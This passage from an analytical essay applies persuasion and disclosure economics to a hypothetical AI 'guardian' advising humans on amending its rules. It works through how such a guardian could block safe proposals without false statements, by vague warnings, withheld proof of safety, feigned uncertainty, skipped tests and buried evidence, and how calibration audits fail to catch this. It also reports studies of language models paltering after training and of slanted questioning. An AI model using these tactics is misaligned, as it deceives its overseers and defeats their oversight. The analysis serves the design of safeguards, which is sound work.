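| 0.01 | 7 | 0.023 | 0.263 | 0.0033 |
| 0.04 | 4 | 0.010 | 0.490 | 0.0132 |
| 0.08 | 3 | 0.013 | 0.653 | 0.0263 |
| 0.12 | 2 | 0.260 | 0.740 | 0.0352 |

Without any advice, the amenders would set the limit at 0.5 and lose 0.0833 on average, so even the two-interval message removes more than half of the loss. Once b reaches 0.25, only one interval is possible, so the guardian can tell the amenders nothing. The short intervals are all at the loose end of the scale. A guardian known to favour strictness can therefore recommend a loose limit quite precisely but a strict one only vaguely.

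The limit still averages 0.5, as it would with full information, because the amenders allow for the guardian's bias toward stricter limits when they interpret each message. But individual limits are less accurate and can be too strict or too lax. At b = 0.12, the amenders set a limit of 0.63 both when the right one is 0.3 and when it is 0.95. The guardian suffers from this as well, since its average loss equals theirs plus b². If it could bind itself, it would reveal everything. A binding method would therefore help both sides here, whereas it helped only the guardian in the yes-or-no vote.

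The table shows the best case. Wolitzky notes that there is always another equilibrium in which the sender's messages mean nothing and the receiver ignores them. *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982)* (Kono and Kandori, 2021) replaces some incorrect statements in the original proof that the interval equilibria exist, without changing the theorem.

### Recommending one option among several

A guardian that cares only about getting a rule replaced may still be believable about which replacement is better. Wolitzky describes an example from Chakraborty and Harbaugh in which a seller has two goods and a customer will buy at most one. The value of each good to the customer, and the value of not buying, are independent and equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. The seller earns the same from either good, so has no reason to lie about which is better. Both gain if the seller names the better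 one. The customer then buys with probability 2/3, compared with 1/2 if the seller says nothing.

Comparisons become less reliable when the adviser does care which option wins and the decision-maker is easier to persuade to accept one of them. *Pandering to Persuade* (Che, Dessein and Kartik, 2013) studies an adviser who ranks the new options as the decision-maker does, but gets nothing if the decision-maker keeps the status quo. Suppose the existing rule is worth 5.25 to the amenders. Replacement A is worth either 1 or 7 and replacement B either 4 or 6, all equally likely, and only the guardian knows the values.

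If the guardian always recommended the better replacement, it would recommend A only when A was worth 7. It would recommend B whenever A was worth 1, and B would then be worth 5 on average. The amenders would accept A but refuse B, although B has the higher average value overall. Knowing this, the guardian would start recommending A even when A was worth 1.

In the equilibrium that Che and colleagues describe, the guardian recommends A in 40% of the cases where A is worth 1 and B is worth 4. This raises the average value of B when it is recommended to 5.25, and the amenders accept B a quarter of the time. At that rate, the guardian is indifferent when the values are 1 and 4, since recommending A gets it 1 for certain and recommending B gets it a one-in-four chance of 4. The amenders' average payoff is 5.7. If the existing rule were worth only 5, they would have accepted honest recommendations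 and averaged 6, so having a better rule to fall back on leaves them worse off. If the existing rule is worth more than 5.5, they reject every recommendation.

The amenders could recover the 6 by giving up their veto and letting the guardian choose. Che and colleagues prove that full delegation beats advice alone whenever advice involves pandering. But their result makes the strong assumption that the guardian ranks the replacements the same way the amenders do.

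What the guardian says about the options it does not recommend can matter too. Callander, Lambert and Matouschek (2020), in *The Power of Referential Advice*, studied experts who recommend one option and also give information about the alternatives, as a doctor might with treatments. Unlike the advisers above, these experts have verifiable evidence. Callander and colleagues found that additional facts can hurt the expert if badly chosen, but well-chosen ones discourage the decision-maker from picking anything except the recommendation. A guardian that wants a limit of 0.60 might prove that 0.60 works and that 0.55 has a serious flaw. The amenders would then be less inclined to choose slightly looser limits, but they would learn very little about 0.30.

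### When the method holds only some of the time

A guardian's commitment to its announced method might also be partial. It might be able to override the method occasionally, or someone with access might be able to tamper with the report. In *Persuasion via Weak Institutions*, Lipnowski, Ravid and Shishkin (2022) modelled a sender who publicly announces a method. The report follows that method with probability χ, the sender's credibility. Otherwise, the sender sees the truth and chooses the message. The receiver cannot tell which has happened.

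In the vote with p = 0.05 and a credibility of 80%, the guardian controls the report on 200 of 1,000 proposals. It warns about all 200, including 190 safe ones. To compensate, it announces a more careful method for the other 800, which warns about all 40 dangerous proposals and only 260 of the 760 safe ones. The guardian still issues 500 warnings in total, of which 50 are correct, and the amenders still reject half of all proposals.

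This works until credibility falls to about 53%, when all false alarms come from overridden reports and none from the announced method. Below that level, the probability of danger after a warning is less than 10%, so the amenders ignore warnings and the share of proposals the guardian can block drops from 50% to zero. A guardian that wants adoption at p = 0.30 loses its influence once credibility falls below about 74%. In both cases, the amenders' average gain is the same on either side of the drop. Safeguards that raised credibility from 50% to 55% would therefore restore all of the first guardian's influence without increasing the amenders' average gain.

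Lipnowski and colleagues show that if the sender would sometimes prefer to hide the truth from the receiver, sudden drops like this occur for some prior and some level of credibility. These drops rarely happen right at full credibility, so small doubts about a guardian's method would usually make little difference.

A receiver with more than two options can benefit from doubts about a report's credibility. Lipnowski and colleagues give the example of a national leader who commissions a central bank report to attract investment. A firm can invest 0, 1 or 2, and it thinks the economy is equally likely to be good or bad. It invests 2 if it believes the probability of a good economy is at least 3/4, and nothing if that probability is below 1/4. When the bank is fully credible, the leader asks for a vague report that moves the firm's belief to 1/4 or 3/4, and investment averages 1.5. The firm's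 expected profit is 1/4, the same as it would earn without the report. When credibility is 2/3, a vague report no longer persuades the firm to invest 2, so the leader commissions one that reveals the truth. Average investment falls to 4/3, and the firm's expected profit rises to 1/3.

The yes-or-no vote cannot provide such a benefit, because a guardian that gives no warning has already revealed that the proposal is safe. Amenders who could also choose a limited trial might get better information from a guardian they only partly trusted.

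Sometimes outsiders can see how often a sender uses each message but not how it chooses between them. Universities, for instance, publish grade distributions without showing how they marked each student. Lin and Liu (2022), in *Credible Persuasion*, call a method credible if the sender cannot gain by secretly changing when it sends each message while keeping the frequencies the same.

Their main example is a used-car seller with 30 good cars and 70 bad ones, who promises to pass all the good cars and 30 of the bad ones. A passed car would then have a 50% chance of being good, which is enough for a buyer to accept it. But an unsold good car is worth more to the seller than an unsold bad one, so the seller would rather fail all 30 good cars and pass 60 bad ones. The published pass rate is 60% in both cases. Buyers can work this out, so they buy nothing. A school that prefers to place its able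 students has no such incentive, so employers can believe its grades.

Lin and Liu prove that every method is credible when the sender cares only about the receiver's action. A guardian that wants rejections and doesn't care which proposals fail would gain nothing by moving its warnings from some proposals to others. If the amenders could hold it to 500 warnings per 1,000 proposals, it would regain its full influence without anyone inspecting its method. A guardian that most wanted to stop safe proposals, perhaps because useful research would reduce people's dependence on it, would behave like the car seller. It could warn about 500 safe proposals and let all 50 dangerous ones through. Amenders who trusted the count would gain 450 from the safe proposals that passed and lose 450 on the dangerous ones.

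### Why calibration is not enough

Comparing the guardian's forecasts with what happens may not show the amenders that it is withholding information. A guardian that knows exactly which proposals are dangerous could still block half of all proposals by warning that each carries a 10% risk. If 10% of those proposals are dangerous and none of the others are, an auditor would find no error in its forecasts.

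Jain and Perchet (2024), in *Calibrated Forecasting and Persuasion*, proved a general result of this kind. Their decision-maker knows nothing about the process being forecast or the expert's strategy. He compares each probability the expert has forecast with how often the event followed, then adds up the gaps, weighting each by how often she gave that forecast. If the total stays within a small tolerance, he takes her forecasts at face value. Otherwise, she incurs a penalty.

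Over the long run, the expert can pass the calibration test by merging truthful forecasts into vaguer ones, but not by making them sharper than the truth. Jain and Perchet illustrate this with weather that stays the same from one day to the next with probability 0.8. The truthful forecast of rain is 80% after a rainy day and 20% after a dry one. An expert who blends these into forecasts of 60% and 40% also passes, while one who forecasts 100% and 0% fails. If the penalty for failing is high enough, the expert's best long-run payoff equals what she could get by committing to a method in Bayesian persuasion. A calibration audit can thus give the guardian credibility that would otherwise require a visible method.

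A forecaster can pass a calibration test while knowing nothing about the process, according to a 1998 result by Foster and Vohra that Jain and Perchet cite. Jain and Perchet also show that a decision-maker who follows calibrated forecasts does at least as well in the long run as one who always repeats the best single action. This gives the amenders some protection, but it is weak. In the vote with p = 0.05, the best single action is to adopt everything, and the guardian's advice is worth no more to the amenders than doing that.

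Some calibration measures reward vagueness. *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure* (2025) proves that, under several widely used measures, a forecaster who replaces every forecast with the average of them all will score at least as well as by reporting truthfully, whatever the outcomes. The paper offers a measure without this fault, but *Truthful Calibration Measures for Sequential Prediction* (2026) shows that when forecasts are made one after another, no measure that reliably separates calibrated from miscalibrated forecasters can make truthful reporting exactly optimal. The proof guarantees only an extremely small gain from misreporting over a long series, so this problem matters less than the guardian's interest in the vote, which a better measure would not remove.

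Scoring the guardian's forecasts for accuracy would show the amenders that its warnings are vague, but not whether it is withholding what it knows. If the guardian revealed which proposals were dangerous, the average squared error of its forecasts would be 0. Its 10% warnings give an error of 0.045, hardly better than the 0.0475 from forecasting 5% every time. A guardian that honestly couldn't tell the proposals apart any better would also score 0.045. Calculating any of these scores also requires finding out how dangerous the rejected proposals would have been.

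Guo and Shmaya studied a sender who is penalized for miscalibration. Their example is the property website Redfin, which defined a "hot home" as one with at least a 70% chance of an accepted offer within two weeks. They tracked 2,150 of these homes in Cook County, Illinois, and found that 53.1% had received an accepted offer in that time. In their model, the penalty for such a gap is its average size multiplied by λ, which represents how much the sender's reputation suffers. When λ is zero, the messages are cheap talk. When λ is high, the sender can do nearly as well as if it had committed to a method.

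In the running example, suppose the guardian values each rejection at 1 and its penalty for miscalibration is λ times the difference between the stated and true probabilities. If it gives a 10% warning about one more safe proposal, the predicted number of dangerous proposals in the warned group rises by 0.1, but the actual number doesn't change, so the extra warning lowers the guardian's payoff by 0.1λ. The guardian gains nothing from this false warning as long as the amenders reject proposals after a warning with a probability of at most λ/10. At that limit, the guardian blocks a quarter of all proposals when λ = 5 and half when λ is 10 or more. A heavier penalty for inaccurate forecasts therefore gives the guardian more influence without making the amenders better off.

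False reassurance is much easier to deter than false warnings. At p = 0.30, a guardian that wants adoption tells the amenders that a group of proposals has a 10% chance of danger. Adding one more dangerous proposal to the group creates a discrepancy of 0.9 instead of 0.1, so a λ of about 1.1 is enough, one-ninth of the penalty needed to keep warnings honest.

Guo and Shmaya contrast their results with models in which the sender must name the actual state and is penalized for being wrong. In those models, a large enough penalty leads to full disclosure, because the sender can avoid it only by telling everything. Amenders could use this by asking the guardian for a verdict of "safe" or "dangerous" instead of a probability. But a guardian that was honestly uncertain would then be penalized for bad luck.

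### Can an AI system commit to a method?

Researchers disagree about whether today's AI systems can commit in the way that persuasion models assume. *Emergent Alignment via Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2026) treats fixing a language model's weights (the numbers that determine how it responds) and deploying it as a form of commitment, and assumes that the user knows each model's rule for conducting a conversation. *Truthful AI Advisors* (Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues, 2026) argues that cheap talk is the better description, because language models usually speak after seeing the relevant facts and cannot bind themselves to a reporting policy that outsiders can verify.

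Fixed weights prevent a guardian from changing its method between cases, but that method could be to say whatever will get each proposal rejected. Amenders who cannot interpret the weights could not distinguish this method from the one the guardian had announced, so for them its statements would still be cheap talk. They could learn something by testing the same system on proposals whose danger they already knew, provided that it behaved the same way in tests as in real cases. A guardian that kept learning over the centuries would not have fixed weights.

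Hasani Balyani and colleagues also tested how language models behave in Crawford and Sobel's problem. Each model was given a number ω between 0 and 1, the bias b and both payoff rules, and sent one message to a receiver. The first part of the study, planned in advance, used GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Llama-3.3-70B. It had five levels of bias, 200 values of ω and three prompts: one neutral, one telling the model to maximise its own payoff, and one stressing honesty. The researchers later added four reasoning models (GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Kimi-K3) and further prompts, for a total of 39,569 calls.

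The models revealed almost everything about ω. On a scale from 0 (the messages carry no information about ω) to 1 (they reveal it fully), the average was 0.96 at b = 0.01 and 0.82 at b = 0.12. The most informative equilibrium would give 0.53 and 0.18. These averages exclude Llama, which broke the required format in 16.4% of its calls. Models typically added their bias to the true number and sent the result. At b = 0.01, 99.5% of reports were within 0.002 of ω + b. Telling a model to maximise its own payoff made almost no difference. Most messages were bare numbers that could be read as estimates or as recommendations, so it is hard to say whether the models were lying.

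In another test, the prompt gave the number of intervals in the most informative equilibrium. Gemini 3.5 Flash then stated a correct interval in 84% to 99% of its messages, depending on the bias, and GPT-5.5 did so in 65% to 80%. Claude Sonnet 5 and Kimi-K3 did so in 20% to 64%, and the four older models almost never did. The planned analysis missed this because it misread messages that named intervals. At a bias of 0.01, it recorded GPT-5.5 as dividing the scale in two, although 80% of its messages gave the exact seven-interval division. Hasani Balyani and colleagues found the error and scored the text directly.

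To test whether the models were calculating the intervals or following the hint, the researchers also gave them a number that was too high by two, for which no equilibrium exists. Gemini 3.5 Flash still gave an interval from the true equilibrium in 9% to 35% of its messages. The other models did so in at most 2%, and GPT-5.5 tended to use the wrong number, with labels such as "Interval 9".

Some of these models can produce the strategic answer when given the number of intervals, but none adopted it unprompted. This does not show that a guardian would be equally open, because openness was also the best choice for the sender in this experiment. The receiver was a statistical procedure that had learned from the messages and the true numbers how to convert one into the other, so it subtracted the bias. At b = 0.12, a sender that revealed everything lost 0.0144 on average, while one that used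 the equilibrium intervals lost 0.0496. Hasani Balyani and colleagues say that their results do not show what the models would do when vagueness gives the sender a better result, and name that as the next experiment to run. A guardian that can block safe proposals with vague warnings would be in that position.

The receiver could also compare the messages with the right answers, which the amenders could not do. If the guardian recommends a limit of 0.62, the right limit might be 0.62, or it might be 0.50 and the guardian has added a bias of 0.12. Amenders who don't know the guardian's bias cannot subtract it, even if every report follows the same simple rule.

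## Withholding evidence without saying anything false

If the guardian had to support its recommendations with evidence that nobody could forge, the amenders would no longer have to guess how much bias to subtract. The guardian could still withhold some of it, but in theory this may gain it nothing, because the amenders can draw conclusions from what it doesn't show them.

### Why hiding evidence can fail

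Suppose the amenders are setting a limit on a technology, and will make it stricter the more dangerous they think the technology is. The guardian wants the strictest possible limit. It holds a sealed measurement of the danger, on a scale from 0 to 100, and the amenders initially consider every value equally likely.

If the guardian never showed its measurement, the amenders would assume an average of 50. But any guardian with a measurement above 50 would do better to show it. Once the amenders expect this, they take silence to mean a measurement between 0 and 50, or 25 on average. Any guardian with a measurement above 25 then does better to show it too, which lowers the average for silence to 12.5, and so on down the scale. In the end only a guardian with a measurement of 0 has no reason to show it, so the amenders learn the measurement in every case. Economists call this unravelling.

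Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* (1981) proves the result for a salesman whose commission rises with the quantity he sells. He may be vague, for instance by saying that a product "meets or exceeds" some standard, but he may not say anything false. He can always show the buyer all his data, so he will make a different report only if it leaves the buyer with an estimate of quality at least as high. The buyer interprets reports correctly, so the buyer's average estimate is the same whether or not the salesman reveals everything. Since his reports never produce a lower estimate than full disclosure would, they cannot produce a higher one either. The buyer therefore assumes the worst that each report allows. Milgrom credits essentially the same argument to a 1980 working paper by Sanford Grossman.

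The argument depends on several assumptions, which translate to the guardian as follows:

- The amenders can verify whatever the guardian shows them, and showing it costs nothing.
- They know which decision the guardian wants.
- They know that it has evidence. Milgrom's buyer can in effect check the statement "I have reported everything I know."
- They can take in all the evidence.
- They are as suspicious of silence as the theory requires.
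- The guardian always gains by moving their estimate a little further in its favour.

Secrecy undermines the first assumption. When evidence is too dangerous to publish, the guardian has an innocent reason to withhold it, and amenders who accept that reason cannot conclude from its silence that the evidence was inconvenient.

The last assumption often fails when the amenders vote yes or no. A guardian that wants rejection at p = 0.30 gets it by default, so it could adopt a policy of never releasing evidence, and the amenders would learn nothing from its silence. Milgrom's salesman would not adopt this policy, because he earns more from every extra unit he sells.

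It also matters a great deal whether the amenders know what the guardian wants. Suppose the guardian always has proof that a proposal is safe or dangerous, and stays silent when the proof goes against its wishes. The amenders think it equally likely to want rejection or adoption. Out of 1,000 proposals at p = 0.30, they would expect silence about 350 safe ones because the guardian wants rejection, and about 150 dangerous ones because it wants adoption. Silence therefore leaves the probability of danger at 30%, so a guardian that wants rejection can hide every proof of safety without changing that estimate.

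Making the guardian's preferences public would solve the problem in this example, but it can backfire in others. In *Advisors with Hidden Motives*, Onuchic (2022) studied a seller who discloses information about what objects are worth to steer buyers from less profitable objects to more profitable ones. If buyers can see how profitable each object is, the seller loses that reason to disclose and may reveal less, which can leave buyers worse off than if they didn't know the seller's motives.

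### When the guardian may have nothing to show

Company managers often have earnings forecasts that would affect the share price, yet many do not publish them. *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (Dye, 1985) explains this by assuming that a manager may have no information. Investors then cannot tell a manager who is hiding bad news from one who has no news, so they don't assume the worst.

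In the running example, suppose p = 0.30 and the guardian wants rejection. With probability h it holds conclusive evidence about a proposal, and otherwise it has none. It shows proof of danger and hides proof of safety. The amenders hear nothing if there is no evidence or if the evidence proves the proposal safe, so

P(danger | silence) = 0.30(1 − h) / (1 − 0.30h).

This equals the threshold of 0.10 when h = 0.20/0.27, or about 0.74. If h is higher, the amenders adopt the proposal after silence, so hiding the evidence does not get it rejected.

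At h = 0.5, the guardian can get safe proposals rejected by withholding proof that they are safe. Of 1,000 proposals, it has proof of danger for 150, proof of safety for 350, and no proof either way for the other 500, of which 150 are dangerous. It discloses only the proof of danger and stays silent about the remaining 850 proposals. Since 150 of those are dangerous, the probability of danger after silence is 17.6%, and the amenders reject them. The guardian has withheld proof of safety in 35% of all cases.

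Even when hiding evidence fails, the amenders can lose a lot. At h = 0.8, they adopt all 760 proposals the guardian says nothing about. Sixty of these are dangerous, and the guardian had no evidence on any of those sixty. The amenders gain an average of 0.16 per proposal. If the guardian had disclosed all its evidence, they would have adopted only the 560 proposals proven safe and gained an average of 0.56.

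The next table applies the same reasoning at h = 0.5 to both starting points and both kinds of guardian.

| Prior p | Guardian wants | Probability of danger after silence | Amenders' response to silence | Average gain if guardian shows everything | Average gain if it withholds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | Rejection | 17.6% | Reject | 0.35 | 0 |
| 0.30 | Adoption | 46.2% | Reject | 0.35 | 0.35 |
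| 0.05 | Rejection | 2.6% | Adopt | 0.725 | 0.725 |
| 0.05 | Adoption | 9.5% | Adopt | 0.725 | 0.50 |

Withholding conclusive evidence harms the amenders only when the default suits the guardian. If the default goes against it, the guardian has to show its evidence to change their minds, and staying silent weakens its case. A guardian that can design its own tests has more power, since at p = 0.05 it could get half of all proposals rejected.

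In general, the guardian can preserve the ban by hiding proof of safety if h ≤ (p − t)/(p(1 − t)), so this works more easily on more cautious amenders, who have a lower threshold t. At a threshold of 0.01, the cut-off for h would rise from 0.74 to about 0.98, so they would keep the ban even if they knew that the guardian had conclusive evidence 97% of the time.

The amenders' decision depends on what they believe h to be. Suppose the guardian finds proof in 90% of cases but they think it does so in only half. They would reject the change if the guardian stayed silent, so it could suppress proof of safety in 63% of all cases. If they knew the true figure, they would put the probability of danger after silence at about 4% and adopt the change. A guardian can therefore hide more evidence if it is modest about its knowledge than if it boasts. It could lead the amenders to underestimate h, without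 saying anything false, by talking at length about the questions it has failed to answer. It could also actually lower h by not running tests whose results it might want to hide.

This kind of withholding is hard to discourage because people usually want AI systems to admit uncertainty. Amenders who punished every "I don't know" would push an honestly uncertain guardian into false confidence, but accepting every one would let a well-informed guardian withhold whatever it liked.

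### Choosing among true findings

A guardian with a great deal of evidence can show the amenders only the true findings that suit it, rather than staying silent. In a second version of his model, Milgrom supposed that the buyer can take in only k of the salesman's N pieces of data. In one equilibrium, the salesman always reports the k most favourable, and the buyer assumes that the rest are no better than the worst of those.

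To make that allowance, the amenders need to know how many findings the guardian chose from. Suppose p = 0.05, and each simulation of life without the ban ends in disaster 20% of the time if the proposal is dangerous and 5% of the time if it is safe. The guardian wants rejection, and the amenders have time to study three simulations. It gives them three disasters, each with a genuine seal, which proves that the disaster occurred in a simulation but not how many simulations were run. If the guardian ran only three, the probability of danger is 77%. If it ran forty and picked the worst three, the probability is 14%. If it ran a hundred, it would very likely have found three disasters even for a safe proposal, so the probability is less than 6% and the amenders should adopt the proposal.

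If the amenders know how many studies the guardian chose from, selected evidence can be more useful to them than the same amount of random evidence. *Strategic sample selection* (Di Tillio, Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2021) works out when this happens. Suppose ten studies each measure a danger with a normally distributed error whose standard deviation is 1. The highest of the ten results is too high by 1.54 on average. Amenders who know that it came from ten studies can subtract 1.54, and the remaining error has a standard deviation of 0.59, compared with 1 for a single study chosen at random.

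This works because extreme errors are rare in a normal distribution, so the highest of ten results is quite predictable. An exponential distribution produces large errors more often, so the highest of ten has a standard deviation of 1.24 and is a worse guide than one random study. Di Tillio and colleagues state the condition using the reverse hazard rate, which is the density at a given result divided by the probability of getting that result or a lower one. Selection always helps the decision-maker if this rate under a higher true value, divided by the rate under a lower true value, rises with the result, and always harms the decision-maker if that ratio falls. An early version of their paper, *Strategic Sample Selection* (2017), had already found that sufficiently thick tails can make selection harmful. This is discouraging for the amenders, because a few enormous cases often account for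 most of the losses from wars and epidemics.

A guardian can also conceal a finding by releasing too much. In the case with p = 0.30 and h = 0.5, suppose a rule obliges the guardian to hand over all its evidence. It gives the amenders a 10,000-page file on each proposal and points out any proof of danger, but it doesn't mention any proof of safety, which takes up a single page. If the amenders can read only 200 random pages of each file, they have a 2% chance of finding a proof of safety that is there, so they would find about 7 of the 350. The other 843 proposals without proof of danger would each have a 17.8% probability of being dangerous, and the amenders would reject them all. Complexity has the same effect if the amenders can find the right page but can't follow the argument on it.

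If the amenders treat an unreadable file as though the guardian had shown them nothing, they face the same problem as when it stays silent. They can't tell whether it is hiding proof or has none, because a guardian with no proof would also have a long and inconclusive file. A rule that forces the guardian to release raw evidence therefore works only if someone can search that evidence.

### How people react to silence and to misleading truths

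In experiments, people are less suspicious of silence than the theory assumes. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, had people play a simple game in which a sender could disclose or withhold private information. Senders disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information. How much they withheld depended closely on how they expected receivers to react, and their expectations were accurate on average. Many receivers were not sceptical enough about what senders had withheld, at least without repeated feedback.

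When h is above 0.74, amenders are protected only if they take the guardian's silence into account. At h = 0.8, they should conclude from silence that the chance of danger is about 8%, and adopt the proposal. If they ignored the silence and kept their estimate at 30%, they would reject it, and the guardian could suppress proof of safety in 56% of all cases. They might never learn of their mistake, because nobody finds out whether a rejected proposal would have been safe.

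Psychologists have also studied people who answer a question with a true but misleading statement. Rogers, Zeckhauser and colleagues (2017), in *Artful Paltering*, call this paltering and distinguish it from lying and from leaving a mistaken belief uncorrected.

In one of their experiments, 80 students each played the owner of a piece of land and negotiated face to face with a buyer. The land was worth far more for commercial development than for housing. The researchers had trained the buyers, who all intended to build commercially, and told the students to ask about this. Some buyers admitted it, and some lied. Others paltered, beginning with "We have only ever developed residential property before."

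| Buyer's answer | Sellers who then believed the plan was commercial | Average lowest price sellers would accept |
|---|---|---|
| Truth | 92% | $53.6 million |
| Palter | 8% | $46.5 million |
| Lie | 3% | $45.2 million |

Paltering worked about as well as lying. The unravelling argument predicts that sellers who get an evasive answer to a direct question will conclude that the truth is unwelcome, but very few did. They also trusted the paltering buyers no less until the researchers revealed the buyers' real plans. Trust in those buyers then fell by 1.85 points on a seven-point scale, compared with 2.24 points for buyers who had lied. This loss of trust depends on discovery, and the amenders may never discover what a guardian left out.

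People also find paltering easier on their conscience than lying. In an online experiment by Rogers and colleagues, 550 people imagined that they were selling a car that had twice failed to start and that a buyer asked whether it had ever had problems. Each participant could tell the truth or send one misleading message. For some the message was a lie, and 55% of them sent it. For the others it was a true remark about how well the car had started in the cold, and 71% sent it, even though the lie gave an 80% chance of a $1 bonus and the palter only 60%.

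The stakes were small, and the students negotiated with actors who followed instructions. One of the five researchers, Francesca Gino, has faced allegations about the data in other papers. According to Many Co-Authors' *Living #49*, three of her four co-authors on this paper then reported that she had collected data only for a separate survey of executives, not for the experiments above. The fourth did not know.

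### Misleading truths from AI systems

Training can make language models more likely to palter, or mislead with true statements. *Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, July 2025) compared two small models, Llama-2-7b and Llama-3-8b, before and after reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model to give the responses that raters prefer. The models acted as shopping assistants in 1,200 scenarios. They could see product features that the customer could not, and the training rewarded them for immediate customer satisfaction.

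After training, paltering rose by 57.8% and became more harmful. In a regression of customers' payoffs, a palter lowered the payoff by 0.49 before training and by 0.89 afterwards, while the harm from unsupported claims hardly changed. Customers were more satisfied with the trained models, even though those models misled them more.

The models also made false claims. When Llama-3-8b had information that a product lacked the feature a customer wanted, it claimed in 11.8% of cases before training, and 67.9% afterwards, that the product had the feature. So the experiment shows the effect of rewarding a model for pleasing the listener, and a model trained under a strict rule against false statements might behave differently. Paltering rose much less on two other sets of questions, by 7.9% and 4.1%. The measurements are also rough. Another language model decided which answers were palters. It agreed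 with the majority of human judges 70% to 90% of the time, but the human judges agreed with one another very little.

Larger models also paltered more when their instructions gave them a conflict of interest. Liang and colleagues told assistants to serve both a user who wanted honest advice and an institution with commercial aims. This raised paltering by 9.7% in GPT-4o-mini. Telling the same model to reason step by step before answering raised paltering by 11.5%.

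Some methods for catching deceptive models would miss this behaviour. Asad, Obadinma and colleagues (2026), in *Confidently Deceptive*, asked models how likely their own answers were to be correct. Low estimates were a good sign of deception. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, detection scores reached 0.99 when the researchers had requested a false answer and 0.89 when they had not. But a guardian that misled the amenders with true statements could honestly report that each one was almost certainly correct.

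An AI system can also influence a decision by choosing what to ask. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (Li, September 2026) tested this with simulated shoppers. In each case, one model asked the shopper a single question about which of two features mattered more, and the shopper answered truthfully. A separate recommender then used the answer to choose between two products, without knowing that either had a sponsor.

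The harmful questions compared the sponsored product's best feature with one on which the products were equal, and left out the rival's best feature. In an example with headphones, the question was whether comfort or battery life mattered more. One shopper cared most about comfort. A second cared most about the omitted feature, but also preferred comfort to battery life. Both answered "comfort", and the recommender gave both the more comfortable headphones, although the second shopper valued that pair at 0.53 and the other at 0.76.

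Across 40 cases, the recommender chose the sponsored product 40% of the time after neutral questions and 70% of the time after slanted ones. Twelve shoppers got a product that was worse for them, and none got a better one. A recommender that followed Bayes' rule produced the same 30-point rise, so the rise did not come from errors in the recommender's reasoning.

Li had explicitly instructed the model to ask slanted questions. When Li said only that the platform would benefit from one product and that the model should remain helpful, the model's questions changed no choices. All 40 cases also used the same simple template and invented shopper preferences, so the result shows that this kind of influence is possible but not how common it is.

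In the same study, a language model reviewed 20 of the conversations in which the shopper was asked a slanted question. It found the final recommendation consistent with the shopper's answer in all 20, including five in which the shopper ended up noticeably worse off as a result. When it checked whether the question had covered the real trade-off between the products, it marked all 20 as failures. Amenders who audit a guardian only by checking that its conclusions follow from the evidence it presents could likewise miss what it left out.

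## Steering a body that decides by vote

Members of a treaty council or legislature differ in how cautious they are, so the guardian may face several risk thresholds. It only has to persuade enough members to settle the vote, and the voting rule determines which ones.

### Whose threshold counts

Suppose the amenders are a cautious member, a middle member and a tolerant member, with risk thresholds of 0.05, 0.10 and 0.30. Each gains 1 if they adopt a safe proposal. If they adopt a dangerous one, the cautious member loses 19, the middle member 9 and the tolerant member 2.33. They would agree about every proposal if they knew whether it was safe. The guardian reports to all of them at once, so they have the same posterior.

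Whenever the cautious member would adopt, the other two would as well, so the cautious member decides if adoption needs all three votes. If it needs two, the middle member decides, and if it needs one, the tolerant member does. The guardian's limits are the same as for a single person with the deciding member's threshold t, namely p/t for blocking and (1 − p)/(1 − t) for adoption.

| Votes needed to adopt | Threshold that counts | Most the guardian can block, p = 0.04 | Most it can get adopted, p = 0.40 |
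|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.05 | 80% | 63% |
| 2 | 0.10 | 40% | 67% |
| 1 | 0.30 | 13% | 86% |

Fully informed members would reject 4% of the proposals at p = 0.04 and adopt 60% of them at p = 0.40. So a supermajority requirement makes it harder for the guardian to persuade the body to adopt a change, but easier to persuade it to reject one. When the requirement rises from one vote to three, the share of proposals the guardian can get adopted falls by 23 percentage points, and the share it can block rises by 67. However, adopting a dangerous proposal hurts every member more than losing a safe one.

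### When a majority would have done better not to listen

*Persuading Voters* (Alonso and Câmara, 2016) studies a politician who wants a proposal approved and can order a policy experiment, such as a pilot scheme. Every voter sees the design and the result, and the proposal passes if at least k of the n voters support it.

In one of their examples, a proposal gives 1.1 to one of three voters and takes 1 from each of the other two, and each voter is equally likely to be the winner. If they know nothing more, all three expect to lose 0.3 and vote no. If they know who wins, the two losers vote it down. The politician therefore orders an experiment that identifies only one of the losers. The other two now each have an even chance of winning, expect to gain 0.05 and vote yes. The proposal always passes, and each voter loses 0.3 on average.

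Alonso and Câmara show that a majority can lose in this way even if the voters would agree on every decision once they knew the truth. Suppose members A, B and C vote on proposals to lift a ban, and a proposal needs two votes to pass. Each member gains 1 if the proposal is safe. A, B and C lose 3, 1 and 0.5 respectively if it leads to an accident, and 4, 9 and 1 if it leads to deliberate misuse. Of 1,000 such proposals, 650 are safe, 250 would lead to an accident and 100 to misuse. Without advice, A and B each expect to lose 0.5 per proposal, so they vote against it and the ban stays.

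A guardian that wants adoption sorts the proposals into two groups of 500 and truthfully tells everyone each group's risks. The first group carries no risk of an accident and a 20% risk of misuse, which is just acceptable to A and easily acceptable to C. The second carries no risk of misuse and a 50% risk of an accident, which B and C will accept. Every proposal passes, and A and B lose an average of 0.5 on each.

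Alonso and Câmara prove that when a proposal needs k votes to pass, and k is short of unanimity, at most k − 1 voters end up better off than they would have been without the experiment. If k voters were better off, the politician could have weakened the evidence a little and won approval more often. Under simple majority rule, the politician's influence therefore never helps a majority and may harm one. Under unanimity it harms nobody, because every voter has a veto.

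This gives voters a reason to prefer a supermajority rule, which may reject too often but forces the politician to supply better evidence. If a majority would reject the proposal without evidence, and all voters agree on which circumstances make it better or worse, then a majority does at least as well under any supermajority rule as under simple majority. If the voters would also agree on every decision under full information, every voter does at least as well under unanimity as under any other rule.

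Alonso and Câmara's politician wants approval, and a high hurdle for the outcome the persuader wants protects the voters. Their result therefore doesn't support making the guardian's rules hard to change if the guardian wants changes rejected. In that case the protective rule is reversed, because the hurdle for rejection is highest when rejection needs every vote, which means that a single vote is enough to adopt a change. The average gains of the three members with thresholds of 0.05, 0.10 and 0.30 show this reversal.

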